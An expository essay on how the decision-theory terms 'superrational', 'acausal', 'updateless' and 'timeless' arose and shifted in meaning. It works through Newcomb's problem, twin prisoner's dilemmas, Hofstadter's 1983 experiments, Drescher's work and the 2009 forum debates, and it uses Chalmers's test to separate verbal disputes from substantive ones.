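# How the changing meanings of "superrational", "acausal", "logical influence" and "updateless" shaped disputes in decision theory

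## Newcomb's problem, three meanings of "if I do this", and a test for verbal disputes

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will come of its choices. The usual rule is to pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if the agent does the act. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about what "if the agent does the act" should mean. From the late 2000s, people interested in artificial intelligence argued about it too, largely on internet forums and in a vocabulary of their own that included "superrational", "acausal", "logical influence" and "updateless". The meanings of these words shifted as people used them, so it can be hard to tell whether a dispute that uses them is about how to choose or only about what the words mean.

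The forum writers' field is called agent foundations, the study of what ideal or artificial agents are and how they should reason. They had a practical reason to care about the "if", because a person can choose by intuition, but someone building a machine that chooses has to write down its rule. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, point out that a decision theorist's formula can also be a procedure for programming a machine. Software also makes the puzzle cases below less fanciful than they look, since anyone who has a program can copy it or run it in advance to see what it will do.

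### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that divided decision theorists, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice and gone away. He put the million in the opaque box if he forecast one-boxing and left it empty if he forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and knows that he is right 99% of the time.

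| | He forecast one-boxing | He forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The first calculation treats the agent's choice as evidence of whether the million is there. If she learns that she takes one box, she should be 99% confident that it is, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. (Yudkowsky and Soares print both $999,000 and $990,000 for this figure; $990,000 is correct.) If she learns that she takes both, the chance of the million drops to 1%, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing is worth more on average as long as the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

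If the contents of the boxes are held fixed, nothing the agent does can change the probability p that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which equals p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by exactly $1,000, whatever p is.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on learning that you do it, so you take one box. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause, so you take both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew this distinction in 1978, building on a proposal Robert Stalnaker made in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. The entry calls an act auspicious if it is a sign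 of a good outcome, and efficacious if it helps to bring one about.

Everyone agrees that the "better by $1,000 either way" argument doesn't always work. A student who reasons "either I'll pass or I won't, and either way studying spoils my evening" is mistaken, because studying changes her chance of passing. The argument works only if the columns of the decision table (the states) are independent of the rows (the acts). The online textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the disagreement between EDT and CDT to the kind of independence required. An evidential theorist wants columns whose probability stays the same whichever act she learns about, while a causal theorist wants columns that her act does not influence, and each accuses the other of making the student's mistake.

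The plainest argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers mostly leave with a million and two-boxers mostly leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the predictor gave the one-boxers better options, just as people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but not because of their tickets. Two-boxers can also imagine a friend who wishes the agent well and has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever the friend saw, she would advise taking both boxes. The agent already knows this, so it seems that the agent should take both. A follower of EDT does not, and would pay a large sum (£100,000, in the textbook's version) to stop the predictor from showing her the contents, since she would take both boxes once she saw them. These arguments need not persuade a committed one-boxer, who will reply that people who take the friend's advice nearly always find the opaque box empty.

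### Three ways to suppose a choice

Both sides use "if" in a way that ordinary English allows. In *Decision Theory*, Buchak considers two sentences, "If the agent took only the opaque box, it would be empty" and "If the agent took both boxes, the opaque box would be empty." Someone who holds the past fixed will find them equally likely, because the money is either already there or not. Someone who reasons backward from the act to the prediction, and then forward to the contents, will find the first almost certainly false and the second almost certainly true. Philosophers call this second reading "back-tracking".

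Yudkowsky and Soares put the point in a formula. Theorists of every party here can agree to maximize

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the value of an outcome, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability of that outcome in the scenario where the agent does a. They differ over the arrow. To fill it in, an agent needs a supposition rule: a rule saying what she imagines different, what she holds fixed, and what she allows to vary as a result.

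Conditioning treats the act as evidence. The agent adds "I do a" to her beliefs and updates them using every correlation, including correlations that run through the past. The arrow becomes the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), the probability of o and a together divided by the probability of a. As Buchak notes, this number is the same whether the act causes a state of the world or is merely correlated with it.

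Intervening treats the act as if it were set from outside. The agent draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects, sets the node for her act, ignores whatever would normally have led her to act that way, and recomputes only what lies downstream. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who worked out the method, writes this operation as do(a). In Newcomb's problem the forecast is not downstream of the act, so it does not change.

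To suppose an output, the agent treats her decision as the answer that a procedure gives to a certain input. She imagines the procedure giving a different answer and changes everything that depends on it. This includes her own act and the behavior of any other system that runs the same procedure or models it accurately. Everything else stays fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares propose this rule in functional decision theory. They compare the agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. No signal passes between the calculators, but it would be odd to imagine one getting a different sum while the other still showed 7336.

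Supposing that a procedure has a different output can mean supposing something impossible. If the procedure in fact outputs "one box" on this input, it does so as a matter of logic, so it could not have output "two boxes". Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from impossible premises. They instead assume that the agent already has a correct graph of what depends on what. So conditioning has a textbook definition and intervening has Pearl's, but supposing an output has no general definition yet, only some persuasive examples.

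In Newcomb's problem, conditioning on the choice favors taking one box, with an expected payoff of $990,000 against $11,000 for taking both. Intervening on the choice favors taking both boxes by $1,000. Supposing an output of the decision procedure favors one box, with the same figures as conditioning, because if the procedure outputs "one box", the predictor very probably foresaw it and filled the box.

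In the prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If they differ, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. They know that they reason alike, and they cannot communicate. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the twin's choice replaces the opaque box and no predictor is needed. Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same in every way that matters to the decision. An agent who intervenes on her act holds the twin's choice fixed and gains $1,000 by defecting. An agent who conditions on her act compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. An agent who supposes an output of her decision procedure also cooperates, because the twin is running the same procedure.

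The conflict can also arise without perfect twins. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a version with prison terms, in which the agent thinks her partner is 80% likely to match her choice. If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Conditioning on confession gives an expected four years, and conditioning on silence gives 2.4, so a follower of EDT stays silent. Intervening favors confession, which saves her three years if the partner confesses and one if the partner does not. It is less clear which choice supposing an output favors, because the two could tend to agree for different reasons. They might be working through the same reasoning, or they might just have grown up in the same town.

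Conditioning and supposing an output have agreed so far, but they give different answers in the smoking lesion problem. In its imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking, and it also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer; people without it get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and survival at $1,000,000. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, conditioning gives the same numbers as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so she refrains. Intervening does not change her chance of cancer, so she smokes and is $1,000 better off. Supposing an output also leads her to smoke, because the lesion, unlike the predictor, does not model her reasoning and would be the same if her procedure gave a different answer.

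| | Conditioning | Intervening | Supposing an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | two boxes | one box |
| Prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | refrain | smoke | smoke |

Yudkowsky and Soares use a test that a causal theorist can accept to show that the difference between a predictor and a lesion is real, and not an artifact of the rule. Suppose a follower of CDT is offered a binding contract to take one box, before the predictor makes his forecast. She signs, because signing now causes the million to be there later. If she is offered a contract never to smoke, she refuses, because signing does nothing about the lesion. The two cases therefore differ even by causal standards, but this doesn't settle what she should do when she later faces the boxes. A causal theorist can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy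 describes, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and still irrational to one-box. The issue matters for machines because, on Yudkowsky and Soares's account, a program that followed CDT and could rewrite itself would drop CDT for future problems of this kind but keep it for any already under way, and so would end up with a rule its designer had not chosen.

The smoking lesion is a poor objection to EDT, though people have often used it as one. If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, an agent who notices the desire already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. Philosophers call this the tickle defense. And in a population of people who all followed EDT and refrained, smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers give it up. One of the cases they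 offer instead is a choice between $1 and $100 in which a cosmic ray very occasionally reverses the agent's decision and makes her need a $1,000 medical check-up. If she believes that she nearly always takes the $1, then learning that she took the $100 is evidence of a cosmic ray, so conditioning on her choice favors taking the $1. The lesion is still useful for tracking what the terms mean, because it readily shows that one-boxers can have different reasons for their choice.

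Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem after half a century of argument. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 39.03% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31.19% toward one, and 30.81% gave some other answer, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. (The total exceeds 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option.) Of the 1,785 people surveyed, 714 skipped the question or did not know enough about it. Decision theorists favor two boxes more strongly. A breakdown of the same survey, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, reports that 73% of them take two boxes and 21% take one, though the group has only 48 people. Neither count distinguishes one-boxers who condition from one-boxers who suppose an output, and the two groups would disagree about the lesion.

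### How to tell when a dispute is about words

When people interpret the same "if" by different rules, they can argue without disagreeing about anything except words, or agree without noticing that they mean different things. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression in the sentence means. A dispute can also be partly verbal, with a real disagreement mixed in. Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people having it as well as on the sentence. Two philosophers who argue over "free will is compatible with determinism" may disagree only about the use of "free will", while two others arguing over the same sentence may disagree about whether anyone deserves punishment.

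Chalmers's method of elimination tests whether a dispute is verbal. The parties stop using the suspect word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about. This new disagreement must not be merely verbal, and resolving it must at least partly resolve the original dispute. If a replacement word also looks suspect, they bar it too and repeat the test. If they find a sentence that qualifies, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and they now have something clearer to argue about. If they find none, the dispute was verbal, with one exception.

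Yudkowsky had recommended much the same practice three years earlier in his blog post *Taboo Your Words* (2008), which borrows the idea from a party game in which players must describe a thing without using its name or the obvious related words. His example is a tree falling in a deserted forest. Albert says it makes a sound, and Barry says it does not. Without the word "sound", Albert has to say that the falling tree sends pressure waves through the air, and Barry has to say that nobody has an experience of hearing. Each man accepts the other's new sentence, so they have nothing left to dispute. But suppose Barry had said that a tape recorder left running in the forest would pick up nothing. He and Albert would then disagree about what happens in the forest, even without the word "sound", and they could settle the matter with a tape recorder.

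The two versions of the advice differ on whether to replace a disputed word with new labels. Chalmers is willing to replace X with X₁ and X₂, one for each party's definition, and then ask what the parties still dispute about each. Yudkowsky warns against inventing a new word and wants a description of what one would observe and of the underlying mechanism. His warning seems safer for a group that often coins terms, since the meaning of a new label can drift as easily as that of an old one. Chalmers himself remarks that people soon use stipulated terms in ways that depart from the stipulation.

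A stubborn party can object that the labels miss the point, because X₁ is what X really is, even if both sides agree on everything about X₁ and X₂. Chalmers replies that at this stage the answer matters only to how we use language. Questions of usage can be worth arguing about, for instance when the effect of a law or contract depends on what a word means, or when a word such as "torture" carries a judgment. But they are separate from what the parties thought they were arguing about.

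The exception concerns words that may have no simpler restatement. Suppose a follower of Kant and a consequentialist (who judges acts by their results) disagree about whether an act is right. Bar "right", and they will disagree about whether one ought to do it. Bar "ought" and every other moral word, and they may find that they agree on all the remaining facts about the act and have no way to state their disagreement. Taken literally, the test would count their dispute as verbal, but Chalmers thinks it more plausible that they have run out of vocabulary. He calls such disputes "bedrock", and his candidates for bedrock concepts include consciousness, existence, and certain moral and epistemic oughts. He has no foolproof way of identifying them, and he insists that people should claim the status only rarely. If two people agree on everything about an object except whether it is a car, nobody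 should believe that "car" is bedrock.

Newcomb's problem seems to run into this exception quickly. One party maintains that the contents of the box depend on the choice, and the other denies it. If the word "depend" is barred, both can agree that no signal travels back to the predictor, that 99% of one-boxers find the million, and that the contents would have been the same if someone had jogged the agent's arm at the last moment. To that extent they were using "depend" for two different relations. But they still choose differently, and they would naturally say they disagree about which of those relations *ought* to guide a choice. The oughts on Chalmers's list are moral and epistemic, and whether the "ought" of rational choice belongs with them is open to argument. If it does, then a failure to restate the dispute without "ought" would not show that one-boxers and two-boxers agree. It is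 much harder to defend "acausal" or "updateless" in this way. Writers explained those words when they brought them into decision theory, so anyone who uses them to express a real disagreement should be able to express it without them.

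## "Superrational" and "acausal" in print, 1983 to 2006

Douglas Hofstadter, an AI researcher, introduced the word "superrational" in his *Scientific American* column in June 1983. He returned to it in September and reprinted both columns, with postscripts, in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). In the June column, he described an experiment in which he wrote to twenty friends and offered each of them one round of the prisoner's dilemma, for real money, against each of the other nineteen. Each player sent in one choice, C (cooperate) or D (defect), which counted in all nineteen games. In each game, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If the choices differed, the defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would therefore earn $57 if everyone chose C and $19 if everyone chose D, but whatever the others chose, a player would earn more by choosing D. The players could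 not consult one another, and Hofstadter instructed them to maximize their own winnings.

Hofstadter hoped that the players would all cooperate. He argued by analogy with arithmetic: a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. If reasoning alone settles what to do in the dilemma, then everyone who reasons well will make the same choice. The only possible outcomes are then all C, which pays each player $57, and all D, which pays $19, so each player should send C. He thinks this holds even if the others' letters are already in sealed envelopes on the table. When the schoolgirl corrects her answer from 49 to 39, she changes her mind about what answers the other envelopes contain, without imagining that the answers themselves have changed.

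The doubtful step is from "we will all answer alike" to "so we should answer C". A defender of D can accept that they will all answer alike and conclude that rational players all defect and get $19 each. The comparison with division doesn't help, because the schoolgirl knows the boy will get whatever she gets but doesn't use this to find the quotient. In the dilemma, the reason for concluding C is what would happen if everyone concluded C. To use that reason, a player has to imagine her reasoning coming out each way and compare the results, which is close to the rule of supposing an output. Hofstadter gave no general account of such a rule, though he remarked that his letter called for reasoning and left no room for choice. A later forum post, *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, treats that remark as the core insight of timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky published in 2010.

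### What superrational players know about each other

The argument works only if each player is rational and can count on the others being rational, on their counting on everyone else to be rational, and so on without end. Hofstadter calls reasoners in this relationship superrational. His definition, which he describes as recursive, is that superrational thinkers take into account "the fact that they are in a group of superrational thinkers". Under this definition, nobody can be superrational alone or among people who are not.

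The definition uses the word it defines, and a player who tried to work through every layer of reasoning about reasoning would never finish. Hofstadter thinks the player can skip the layers once she sees that the situation is symmetric. Everyone has the same options, payoffs and information, so the rational choice is the same for all of them. She then only has to ask which letter would be better for her if everyone sent it.

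Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, invented a puzzle that shows how much depends on what the players believe about each other. Twenty former classmates sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who held back get nothing. Nobody can gain by exploiting the others' restraint, so the only reason to push is fear that someone else will. If a player thinks that the other nineteen decide independently, she should hold back only if each of them is at least 89% likely to do so. Hofstadter describes how a player might waver slightly, realize that the others are probably wavering too, and take that as a much better reason to waver. He calls this "reverberant doubt", and it may lead quick reasoners to the bad outcome sooner than slow ones.

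In the real experiment, fourteen players defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Several defectors gave the causal theorist's argument. One of them, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over the choice but could not justify cooperating when his letter would not affect anyone else's. One cooperator had flipped a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Hofstadter complained that the cooperators had chosen C "for the wrong reasons".

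This is weak evidence about superrational players, because the letter did not give the friends enough information to make them a superrational group. It described them as very bright, and about equally so. Hofstadter later wished he had added that they were all very rational, that reasoning alone should decide, and that everyone was reading the same instructions. In September he pointed out that the defectors got $43 each, less than the $57 they would have got if everyone had cooperated. But a single defector who switched to cooperating while everyone else's choice stayed the same would have got $18.

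### The twenty-player lottery

The June column also contains a puzzle that identical choices cannot solve. An oil trillionaire offers $1 billion to twenty leading rational thinkers, who have no way to contact one another. Any of them may send a telegram. If exactly one arrives, its sender gets the money; if none or several arrive, nobody gets anything. If all twenty must do the same thing, sending and not sending are equally useless. Hofstadter's solution is for everyone to use the same die. If each player sends a telegram with probability p, the chance that exactly one arrives is

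20 × p × (1 − p)¹⁹,

which is greatest at p = 1/20. It then equals (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38%. (There is a 36% chance that nobody enters and a 26% chance that several do.) Each player has a little under a 2% chance of the billion. In the two-person prisoner's dilemma, dice add nothing: if both players cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which keeps rising until p reaches 1.

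A player whose roll means she should stay out will wonder why she should comply, since she then has no chance of winning. Hofstadter replies that someone who ignores the die never really decided to abide by it. This seems too quick, because his own argument can be applied again after the roll, and it then favors rolling again. If all the players with bad rolls stay out, none of them can win, but if they all roll a second time and enter with probability 1/20, each has a small chance. Yet a group that planned from the outset to reroll would cut each member's overall chance of winning from 1.9% to 1.4%. To keep to the better plan, a player has to judge it by its value before the roll and disregard what she has seen since. Later writers argued about that requirement under the name "updateless".

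Nobody played this lottery, but Hofstadter ran a milder one for his readers, with a real prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. Readers could claim any number of entries on a single postcard. He guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. Their best common plan was for each to roll a 6,667-sided die and send in a single entry if one particular face came up, for an expected prize of nearly $520,000. More than 2,000 cards and letters arrived. Of these, 1,133 claimed one entry, 33 claimed a million and 14 claimed a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). Some readers defined numbers so large that he could not tell whose was largest, and the prize was effectively zero. These figures are weaker evidence about typical readers than they seem, because one googolplex was enough to destroy the prize, and readers who rolled the die and lost had no reason to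 write in, although a few did.

### Three readings of "superrational"

The columns support at least three claims, and later uses of the word often run them together.

One of Hofstadter's arguments is about what rationality is. It holds that a valid argument must convince every rational thinker, so rational players in the same position must make the same choice, and defecting was never rational. In September 1983 he wrote that among people who understand their joint situation, rationality that looks only to individual gain "is not rational, period".

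Another is that people with similar minds tend to choose alike, so a player's own choice is evidence about the others'. Hofstadter compares this to forecasting an election from a few early returns, and writes that "to sample yourself is to sample the field". This evidence can be stronger or weaker, and it isn't by itself a reason to cooperate. His friend Scott Buresh noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and correctly predicted six or seven cooperators. He then treated the other players' choices as fixed and defected. Someone who follows evidential decision theory would have let the prediction vary with her own choice.

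The remaining claim is a solution concept, game theorists' term for a rule that picks outcomes from a game's payoffs. This rule picks the best of the outcomes in which everyone does the same thing, without reference to the players' minds.

These claims agree about exact copies but not about opponents who are only similar. Suppose a player faces one opponent who will match her letter with probability q, whichever she sends. If she conditions on her own choice, Hofstadter's payoffs give an expected payoff of 3q for C and q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q, for D. C is better only if q is above 5/7, about 71%.

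| | Opponent matches 80% of the time | Opponent matches 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about rationality | no verdict: she cannot assume that both reason ideally | no verdict, for the same reason |
| Claim about evidence, with conditioning | cooperate ($2.40 against $1.80) | defect ($2.60 against $1.80) |
| Solution concept | cooperate | cooperate |

So two people can both endorse "superrationality" and give opposite advice about the same opponent.

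Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, give the solution concept an exact form. Take a game in which all players have the same actions available, and write πᵢ(a, …, a) for player i's payoff when everyone does a. An action a* is superrationally justifiable if

πᵢ(a*, …, a*) ≥ πᵢ(a, …, a) for every player i and every action a.

The comparison covers only the diagonal of the payoff table, where everyone's actions match. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept, no player can gain by changing only her own action. In the prisoner's dilemma, comparing only the diagonal outcomes selects mutual cooperation, but the Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

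The exact form makes it easier to find games where the rule does badly. Suppose two players each win a point only when they choose *different* actions. Superrational players who may toss coins average half a point, while each Nash equilibrium in which the players choose differently gives both a full point. The rule can also fail to give an answer. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet, so no shared action is best for both. Letting them randomize does not help. (Tohmé and Viglizzo print probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 for boxing as the two players' optima. Those are the worst probabilities for each player when both use the same one; the best are 1 and 0, so the players still disagree.) A superrational outcome always exists in symmetric games, where swapping the players' positions just swaps their payoffs. Even there,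 two actions may tie for best, and players who pick different ones may get nothing. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) avoids this by assuming that there are no ties, and also extends superrationality to games that are not symmetric.

Tohmé and Viglizzo also notice that the diagonal rule gives the players no reason to follow it. They supply a reason using types, a device from the economist John Harsanyi. A player's type sums up her beliefs, including those about the other players' actions and types. Types let them replace Hofstadter's endless chain of "counting on" with a mathematical object, and they prove that some of the type spaces they need exist. They then look for beliefs that lead a player to the superrational action by narrowing the choices she can conceive of. They judge that only a limited view of the problem can generally justify that action. Hofstadter thought nearly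 the opposite, that superrational players see more of their situation than ordinary rational ones do.

### Drescher's acausal means and ends

The computer scientist Gary Drescher approached the same cases through free will. His book *Good and Real* (2006) asks how a machine in a deterministic universe can make choices. Tom Clark's 2006 review, also titled *Good and Real*, quotes his answer that choosing is a mechanical process of examining what would be the case if one took this or that action, and then selecting one by preference. On this view, the fact that an outcome was settled in advance doesn't show that nobody chose it, just as it doesn't show that a motor exerted no force.

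An action is normally a means to an end because it causes the end. Drescher thinks an action can also serve an end it does not cause, as long as the end "would be the case if" the agent acted. He calls this link a subjunctive means-end relation, and he calls the motive behind such actions "acausal self-interest". "Acausal" here means that no causal path runs from the choice to the outcome. The choice itself still has a cause, as every choice does in the universe Drescher describes.

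Drescher (2009), in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, illustrates the idea by raising his hand. A past state of the universe is a P-state if the laws of physics lead from it to his right hand being up a billion years later. If he would like the universe to have been in a P-state a billion years ago, he only has to raise his right hand now. He could not have raised it unless the universe had been in a P-state then, though raising it does not change the past.

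His most demanding example is a Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor simulates the agent seeing a million dollars in the large box, and puts the million there only if the simulated agent leaves the thousand dollars in the small one. Drescher holds that a real agent who sees the million should still take only the large box, because if she were to take both, the million would not be there. Conditioning does not support this choice, since she can already see the money, and learning that she takes both boxes would not make her doubt it is there. Intervening does not support it either. He calls the theory in his book "modified evidentialist", but it departs substantially from evidentialism in this case.

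A 2009 reviewer of *Good and Real* on the Bayesian Investor blog agreed with Drescher's conclusions but could not see why a subjunctive relation should count for more than a correlation unless it was really a causal relation. The reviewer preferred to say that taking one box *causes* the million to be there, in a counterintuitive sense of "cause". The disagreement over that word looks verbal, because both recommend taking one box and neither needs to claim that the agent can alter a box already filled. But Drescher still needs a rule for which correlations an agent should act on, and he concedes that he has only examples and no formal theory of the subjunctive relation. The examples also differ in kind, since the raised hand depends on physical law and the prisoner's dilemma depends on two people solving the same problem correctly.

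Drescher bases his ethics on the prisoner's dilemma. In his version, mutual cooperation pays $99 each, mutual defection pays $1 each, and a lone defector gets $100 while the cooperator gets nothing. If both players are sure to find the correct answer, they will reach the same one, so each cooperates for the sake of the other's cooperation. He then drops the requirement that the person you help be the person who helps you. Your decision to help a stranger may mirror someone else's decision to help you, even if that person never hears of it, and even if you already know that they helped. This gives self-interested agents a reason to follow something like the Golden Rule. It also connects his ethics to the transparent boxes, because someone who would take both boxes after seeing the million has, by the same reasoning, no self-interested reason to help others once she knows that others have helped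 her.

Drescher acknowledges that the argument assumes perfectly rational players who know that the others are perfectly rational. He calls this Hofstadter's "superrationality" assumption, so he uses the word for a premise about the players. He hoped that a weaker link between less rational people would still justify cooperation, but knew of no satisfactory treatment. If players conditioned on their own choices, the other player would only have to be more than 50.5% likely to make the same choice for cooperating to be worth more with his payoffs. That doesn't settle his question, because the transparent boxes show that the relation he relies on is not conditioning.

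Some later writers kept Drescher's sense of "acausal". The forum post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* shortens "subjunctive acausal means-end link" to SAMEL and contrasts it with a causal link, in which the choice brings about the goal. It also reports Drescher's view that people tend to call actions ethical when they implicitly recognize SAMELs, and selfish when they recognize only causal links. Yudkowsky and Soares's "subjunctive dependence" is narrower because it relates systems that compute the same function, which excludes the raised-hand example. "Acausal trade" departs further from Drescher because it refers to an exchange between agents, while his means-end relation can hold without another agent.

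## How "timeless" and "updateless" became rival names, 2009 to 2011

Drescher had examples of choices that serve an end without causing it, but no formal rule for them. By the summer of 2009, Yudkowsky had said on LessWrong, the forum he had started that February, that he had such a rule. He called it timeless decision theory (TDT) but had not published it. On 13 August, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Since there seemed "little hope" of seeing Yudkowsky's theory soon, Dai had combined ideas from the forum with some of his own.

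Dai's post partly succeeded as a reconstruction of TDT. Yudkowsky congratulated Dai in the comments on finding its key insight, which is to treat the consequences of a decision as the consequences of a program giving a certain output. Yudkowsky had withheld this insight because he wanted to save it for a possible PhD thesis and because he used the puzzle to test would-be AI researchers. Another commenter asked what people who wrote "TDT" thought they were talking about, since nobody but Yudkowsky had read it.

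Dai's original post did not contain the word "updateless". The online copy now has a sentence about "Updateless Decision Theory" at the end, which Dai marked as a later addition.

### The first algorithm

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, that has access to its own source code. It works as follows.

1. S receives an input X, a string that holds all of the agent's memories and sensory data.
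2. S considers each output Y that it could return.
3. For each Y, S looks through a list of programs, P₁, P₂ and so on, which represent the worlds the agent cares about. It estimates how they would all run if S returned Y on input X.
4. S returns the output with the highest expected utility.

Tyrrell McAllister restated this more exactly in a later note, *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Write E for one complete history of all the world-programs, U(E) for its value, and M(X, Y, E) for the probability that the programs run that way if the algorithm returns Y on input X. The algorithm picks the Y that maximizes

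EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories.

Most of the difficulty is in M, which Dai calls the "mathematical intuition". If a world-program runs S on X, it will obviously receive Y. But a program might instead run another subroutine that always agrees with S, or one that returns only the first bit of S's answer, and those results change too. M has to detect such connections. Dai had no account of how it could, and he listed the handling of mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. His algorithm therefore uses the rule of supposing an output without specifying how to work out the consequences.

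The algorithm also never revises the agent's probabilities. The input X determines which of its outputs S is choosing, but the weights on the worlds don't change. The agent can still respond to what she sees, as Dai showed with an example. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent predicts the color of each ball as it is drawn, under a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. Her best first prediction is a 5/10 chance of red. If the first ball is red, her best next prediction is 4/9, and if that one is red too, 3/8. A Bayesian would reach the same numbers by updating. Dai's agent reaches them by choosing the prediction that scores best as a response to the draws so far. Worlds with different draws don't affect this choice, because her response to these draws changes nothing in them.

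Updating and not updating can give different advice only when the worlds an observation rules out depend on the agent's response to it.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov, a frequent contributor to the forum, had invented such a case, called counterfactual mugging, in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. In Dai's version, if it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the agent must decide whether to hand over the $100.

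| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, being someone who gives the $100 has an expected value of $4,950. But once the coin lands heads, giving only loses $100, because the $10,000 was on offer only if the coin landed tails.

Dai wrote the problem as a short program. The tails world, where nobody asks S for money, contains the predictor's forecast of what S returns on "heads", and M should detect the connection. An agent who updated on heads would discard that world, but here both worlds keep their weight of one half, so S returns "give". Even if the predictor is imperfect, giving has the higher expected value at these stakes as long as it raises the chance of the $10,000 by more than one percentage point.

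Yudkowsky objected in the comments that once the agent has seen the coin, her probability for the other outcome is no longer 0.5, and said he did not know how to handle this. The case was outside the class of problems that TDT covered. Dai answered that his agent keeps the original probabilities, and Yudkowsky replied that he must have missed that part. After more thought, Yudkowsky wrote that there might be an argument that forces anyone who expects to face such problems to accept Dai's "updateless" decision theory, and he put the word in quotation marks.

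He also found this hard to accept, calling it "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards". Suppose a fair coin is tossed. On tails, you wake in a red room. On heads, one copy of you wakes in a red room and a vast number wake in green ones. If you wake in a red room and think of yourself as a random pick from the copies, the color is overwhelming evidence for tails. An agent who follows Dai's algorithm will still act as if tails were 50% likely, and Yudkowsky could not say what, if anything, she believes about the coin.

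Dai credited Nesov with both the problem and the solution, and claimed only an easier formulation for himself. Nesov said he had been recommending "no-updating" for months and that the idea was not really new, because it was ordinary expected utility applied to a whole strategy instead of a single decision. Drescher pointed out in the same discussion that his book had a similar case. In one version of his transparent boxes, the agent can see that the large box is empty, and he argues that she should still leave the thousand dollars, for the sake of the million she would have had if a random event had gone the other way.

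### TDT in outline, and a name for the alternative

Dai asked why Yudkowsky had never mentioned that TDT was mostly about logical uncertainty, which would have saved people a lot of guessing. Yudkowsky answered on 19 August with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). His one-sentence summary of the theory begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement" and extends this to every other copy or simulation of that computation.

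The longer version starts from causal graphs. Yudkowsky uses a pair of distant calculators, as he later did with Soares, to show what the usual graphs leave out. Someone who knows the complete initial state of both calculators should, by the usual rules, treat their displays as independent, yet seeing one answer tells her the other. His remedy is to add a node for the unknown answer, with arrows to both displays. He adds another for the output of the agent's decision computation, and she intervenes on that node instead of on her physical act. In the notation used earlier for suppositions, she picks the action A that maximizes

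Σ P(this computation yields A ↪ O | rest of universe) × U(O),

summed over the outcomes O.

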